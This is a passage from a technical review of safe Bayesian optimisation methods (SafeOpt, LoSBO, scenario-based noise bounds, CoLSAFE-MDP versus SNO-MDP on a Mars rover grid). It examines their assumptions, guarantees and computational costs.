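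Fiedler and colleagues tested both mistakes with the theoretical multiplier. When the length-scale was four times too long, 12.57 per cent of runs violated the constraint. When it was a fifth of the true value, the algorithm found worse options. The type of kernel mattered less, as performance hardly changed when the functions came from a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$ and the algorithm assumed a squared exponential kernel with the same length-scale.

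A larger norm bound $B$ does not always make up for a length-scale that is too long. On a continuous domain, a function with a finite norm under one squared exponential kernel may have no finite norm under a kernel with a longer length-scale, and in that case no value of $B$ is valid.

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses a GP to search for the best option, usually re-estimates the length-scale as data arrive. This is risky for an agent that must stay safe, because all its readings come from certified ground, which may be smoother than the ground beyond. An older method by Berkenkamp and colleagues gradually shortens the length-scale and raises the norm bound, so that the model eventually becomes rich enough to represent the true function, but the agent may take unsafe actions before then.

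Recent applications still choose these numbers by convention. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tune the tilt and beam width of simulated mobile-phone antennas while trying to keep enough users connected. They describe their safety guarantees as formal, but they chose a length-scale of 1 partly because it is standard in the literature, and $\beta = 2$ because it explored well. Their formula takes the square root of $\beta$, so the error bars extend only 1.41 standard deviations each way. They also start each antenna's model with ten data points from a similar antenna, with extra uncertainty added, so a certificate can depend on data about a different function. An operator may accept the risk that a mistake leaves some users without signal, but SafeOpt's theorems do not cover that risk.

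### Safety from the Lipschitz constant alone

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), which Fiedler and colleagues propose, takes the GP out of the safety rule altogether. It assumes that no reading is wrong by more than a known amount $E$. After a reading $y$ at option $s'$, it certifies every option $s$ for which

$$y - E - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

This is SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule with $y - E$ in place of the GP's lower bound. In the corridor, with $L = 0.5$ and $E = 0.2$, a reading of 1.0 at cell 0 gives cell 1 a lower bound of 0.3 and cell 2 a lower bound of $-0.2$.

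If $L$ and $E$ are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty. The GP is now used only to choose where to measure, so the designer can change the kernel, the length-scale or the multiplier during a run without affecting safety. In the experiments above, LoSBO used a multiplier of 2, never violated the constraint and performed best. But it lacks SafeOpt's proof that the agent will explore everything it can. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some functions, but found none in their experiments.

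In these tests, LoSBO received a valid $L$ computed from the true function. Tokmak and colleagues object that $L$ is unknown in practice too, and about as hard to estimate as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that an agent can't safely estimate $L$ from data, since it would need readings from places that might be unsafe. But they argue that engineers understand a limit on the rate of change and have long worked with one. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. This is reasonable for a motor with well-understood physics, but less convincing for a rover, because $L$ would have to cover rocks and crater rims that nobody has seen.

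The noise bound $E$ can also fail. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no finite $E$ always holds. If the designer sets $E$ to three standard deviations, a single reading has a 0.13 per cent chance of being too high by more than $E$, but the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 readings is 74 per cent. One such reading can produce a false certificate, which LoSBO never withdraws. A very large $E$ makes this unlikely but lowers every bound, and repeated readings don't fully compensate, because LoSBO uses each reading separately instead of averaging them.

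### Noise with heavy tails

Some measurement errors are neither bounded nor sub-Gaussian. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, mention network delays and radar as examples. The noise may also depend on where the agent measures. The inequalities of Martinez-Taboada and colleagues cover some noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian, if large errors become exponentially rare and the designer knows the relevant parameters. They do not cover Student's $t$ noise, whose tails shrink only as a power of the error.

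Tokmak, Schön and Baumann need only a noise model that a computer can sample from. At step $t$ the algorithm draws a number of imaginary errors and takes the largest as a bound $\bar\varepsilon_t$ on the real one. With their settings and a single unknown function, it draws 71 errors at the first step and 158 at step 100. The multiplier is then at most

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon_1^2 + \dots + \bar\varepsilon_t^2},$$

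where $\lambda$ is the noise variance in the GP model.

This formula allows for all the errors pointing in the same direction. If each bound equals $\bar\varepsilon$, the second term grows as $\sqrt{t}$. The standard deviation at a state that the agent measures repeatedly shrinks as $\sqrt{\lambda/t}$, so the half-width of the interval levels off at about $\bar\varepsilon$, the largest plausible single error, however many readings the agent takes. This limit makes it hard to determine when Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm is certain to finish, a question they leave open.

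The proof also assumes that all the sampled bounds hold at once, although it allows each one to fail with probability up to 10 per cent. This probably matters little in practice, since most errors are far below their bounds and only the sum of squares counts.

In a simulation with Student's $t$ noise, the new algorithm stayed safe, while one with the standard multiplier did not. But the standard algorithm used a noise scale of $R = 0.00001$, while the simulated noise had a standard deviation of about 0.11 in the middle of the range, roughly ten thousand times larger. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a badly wrong $R$ rather than how much heavy tails harm an algorithm with a sensible $R$. The new method still requires the norm bound.

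### Sampling whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) applies the sampling idea to the unknown function itself and needs neither $B$ nor $L$. The designer writes the function as a sum of fixed shapes with random coefficients. The computer draws many such functions, adjusts each one to fit the readings up to simulated noise, and uses the lowest and highest values at each option as the ends of that option's error bar. The shapes can include sudden jumps, which the GP methods for the rover exclude.

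In an example with 1,000 options, a standard result requires 21,338 sampled functions for error bars that contain the true function with 90 per cent probability. Only 41 of those functions touched the edge of the error bars. A refined result uses this fact to reduce the requirement to 674 functions, though the computer drew 1,877 in total to determine that number. On the real pendulum, the method tuned two controller settings in 20 trials with no violation.

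The 90 per cent applies to each trial separately. Adding up a 10 per cent risk over 20 trials gives a bound of 200 per cent, which guarantees nothing about the whole run. A designer could keep the total risk to at most 10 per cent by allowing only 0.5 per cent per trial, but this would require many more samples.

The guarantee also assumes that the true function has the same distribution as the sampled ones after every reading. The adjustment to the readings generally differs from Bayesian updating, so this assumption can fail even if the designer's initial model was right. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

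Allowing for abrupt changes in the function also widens the error bars between measurements. Every remedy still needs some assumption that links unmeasured points to measured ones. A designer can only choose the form of that assumption, which may be a bound on the function's norm, a limit on its steepness or a prior distribution over functions. It is sensible to choose the form best supported by the available knowledge.

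### The cost of the matrix calculation

Even if all the assumptions hold, a GP may be too slow. The usual method factorises a matrix with one row for each reading, which takes about $t^3/3$ multiplications for $t$ readings. That is about 330 million for 1,000 readings and 330 billion for 10,000.

On a map with a fixed number of cells, the agent can avoid the cubic growth by storing the joint Gaussian distribution of all $K$ cell values and updating it after each reading. Each update takes about $K^2$ multiplications, regardless of how many readings came before. That is 2.6 million for a map of 1,600 cells, but a trillion for a map of a million cells.

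*A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) replaced the GP in SafeOpt with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby readings that takes far less computation. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) gave safety and optimality guarantees for a version of the method. Murali and colleagues then adapted the method to MDPs in CoLSAFE-MDP, which follows the two phases of SNO-MDP but has no early stopping test.

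In the simplest version, the estimate for a cell is the average of all readings within a distance $q$ of it, called the bandwidth. The agent stores a running total and a count of these readings for each cell. A new reading changes the total and count only for cells within $q$ of it, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of readings.

The method does not need a norm bound. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant for both reward and safety, as well as sub-Gaussian noise with scale $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error at every cell with $N$ readings in range is then at most

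$$Lq + \frac{R\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{1+N}}{\delta}}.$$

The first term is a bias that more data do not remove. It arises because the average includes readings from other cells, where the true value may differ by up to $Lq$. The second term is due to noise and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. With the settings that Murali and colleagues used ($L = 0.08$, $q = 1$, $R = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.05$) and 1,600 cells, the bound is 0.35 after one reading, 0.15 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below $Lq = 0.08$.

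The bias limits where the agent can go. In the Mars test, slopes of up to 29 degrees were safe. On ground with the same steepness everywhere, the lower bound settles 0.08 below the true value, and the agent must subtract another 0.08 to certify a neighbouring cell. It may therefore be unable to extend its certified set across ground steeper than about 21.5 degrees. The bias also weakens the guarantee on reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the theorem allows a loss of more than 16 out of a possible 100, however long the agent explores.

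On a grid, the designer can remove the bias by making the bandwidth smaller than the distance between cells. The agent then averages only readings from the same cell and learns about neighbours only through $L$, much like the simple algorithm that Losalka and Scarlett compared with SafeOpt. A GP, by contrast, also uses readings from neighbouring cells, but its bias is at most $B$ times the posterior standard deviation, which shrinks as readings accumulate.

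### SNO-MDP against CoLSAFE-MDP on Mars

Murali and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a crater site on Mars, which they describe as a 40-by-40 grid with one-sixth of the cells unsafe. SNO-MDP used its early stopping test, ES2.

| Measure | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP with ES2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
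| Computing time, collecting reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |

The first row can't be right as described, because a 40-by-40 grid has 1,600 cells, and if one-sixth are unsafe, at most about 1,333 can be safe. Either the grid was larger than stated or the count includes something other than distinct safe cells. The figure of 674 is possible, but the ratio between the two is hard to interpret without knowing what the counts include. ES2 is meant to stop the agent from certifying cells it doesn't need, so a smaller certified set is not a failure in itself. The difference in reward is more informative.

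The comparison also depends on the settings that Murali and colleagues had to change for SNO-MDP. On the synthetic grid, they reduced the safety length-scale from Wachi and Sui's 2 to 1 and raised $\beta$ from 2 to 4.1. Both changes make the agent more cautious. Murali and colleagues kept these settings for Mars, although Wachi and Sui had used a length-scale of 15 metres for the Martian terrain.

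A length-scale of 1 means that neighbouring cells have a correlation of only 0.61, whereas CoLSAFE-MDP could assume that safety never changes by more than 0.08 from one cell to the next. This much stronger smoothness assumption probably accounts for part of its lead. The 0.08 limit also came from the synthetic grid, and it implies that the terrain needs at least seven cells to go from level ground to an unsafe slope. If the real site is rougher than that, the theorem does not apply, even though the agent had no accidents.

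SNO-MDP's single violation suggests that hand-set error bars may be unreliable on real terrain, but one violation in one experiment is too little evidence to compare the safety of the two methods.

The saving in computation is more certain because it follows from how the estimator works. On the synthetic grid, CoLSAFE-MDP's computing time stayed almost flat between 50 and 300 iterations, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply, and the two reached similar rewards. In the Mars experiment, CoLSAFE-MDP was 14 times as fast as SNO-MDP during exploration but only about 2.4 times as fast over both phases, because the second phase took most of the time.

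Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more iterations than SNO-MDP to expand the safe set. For a rover that takes a minute over each step, 10 seconds of computing for the whole exploration phase is negligible, and extra driving takes far longer. The estimator that needs less computation better suits an agent that can move with little time or energy and either takes many readings per second or has a very weak processor.
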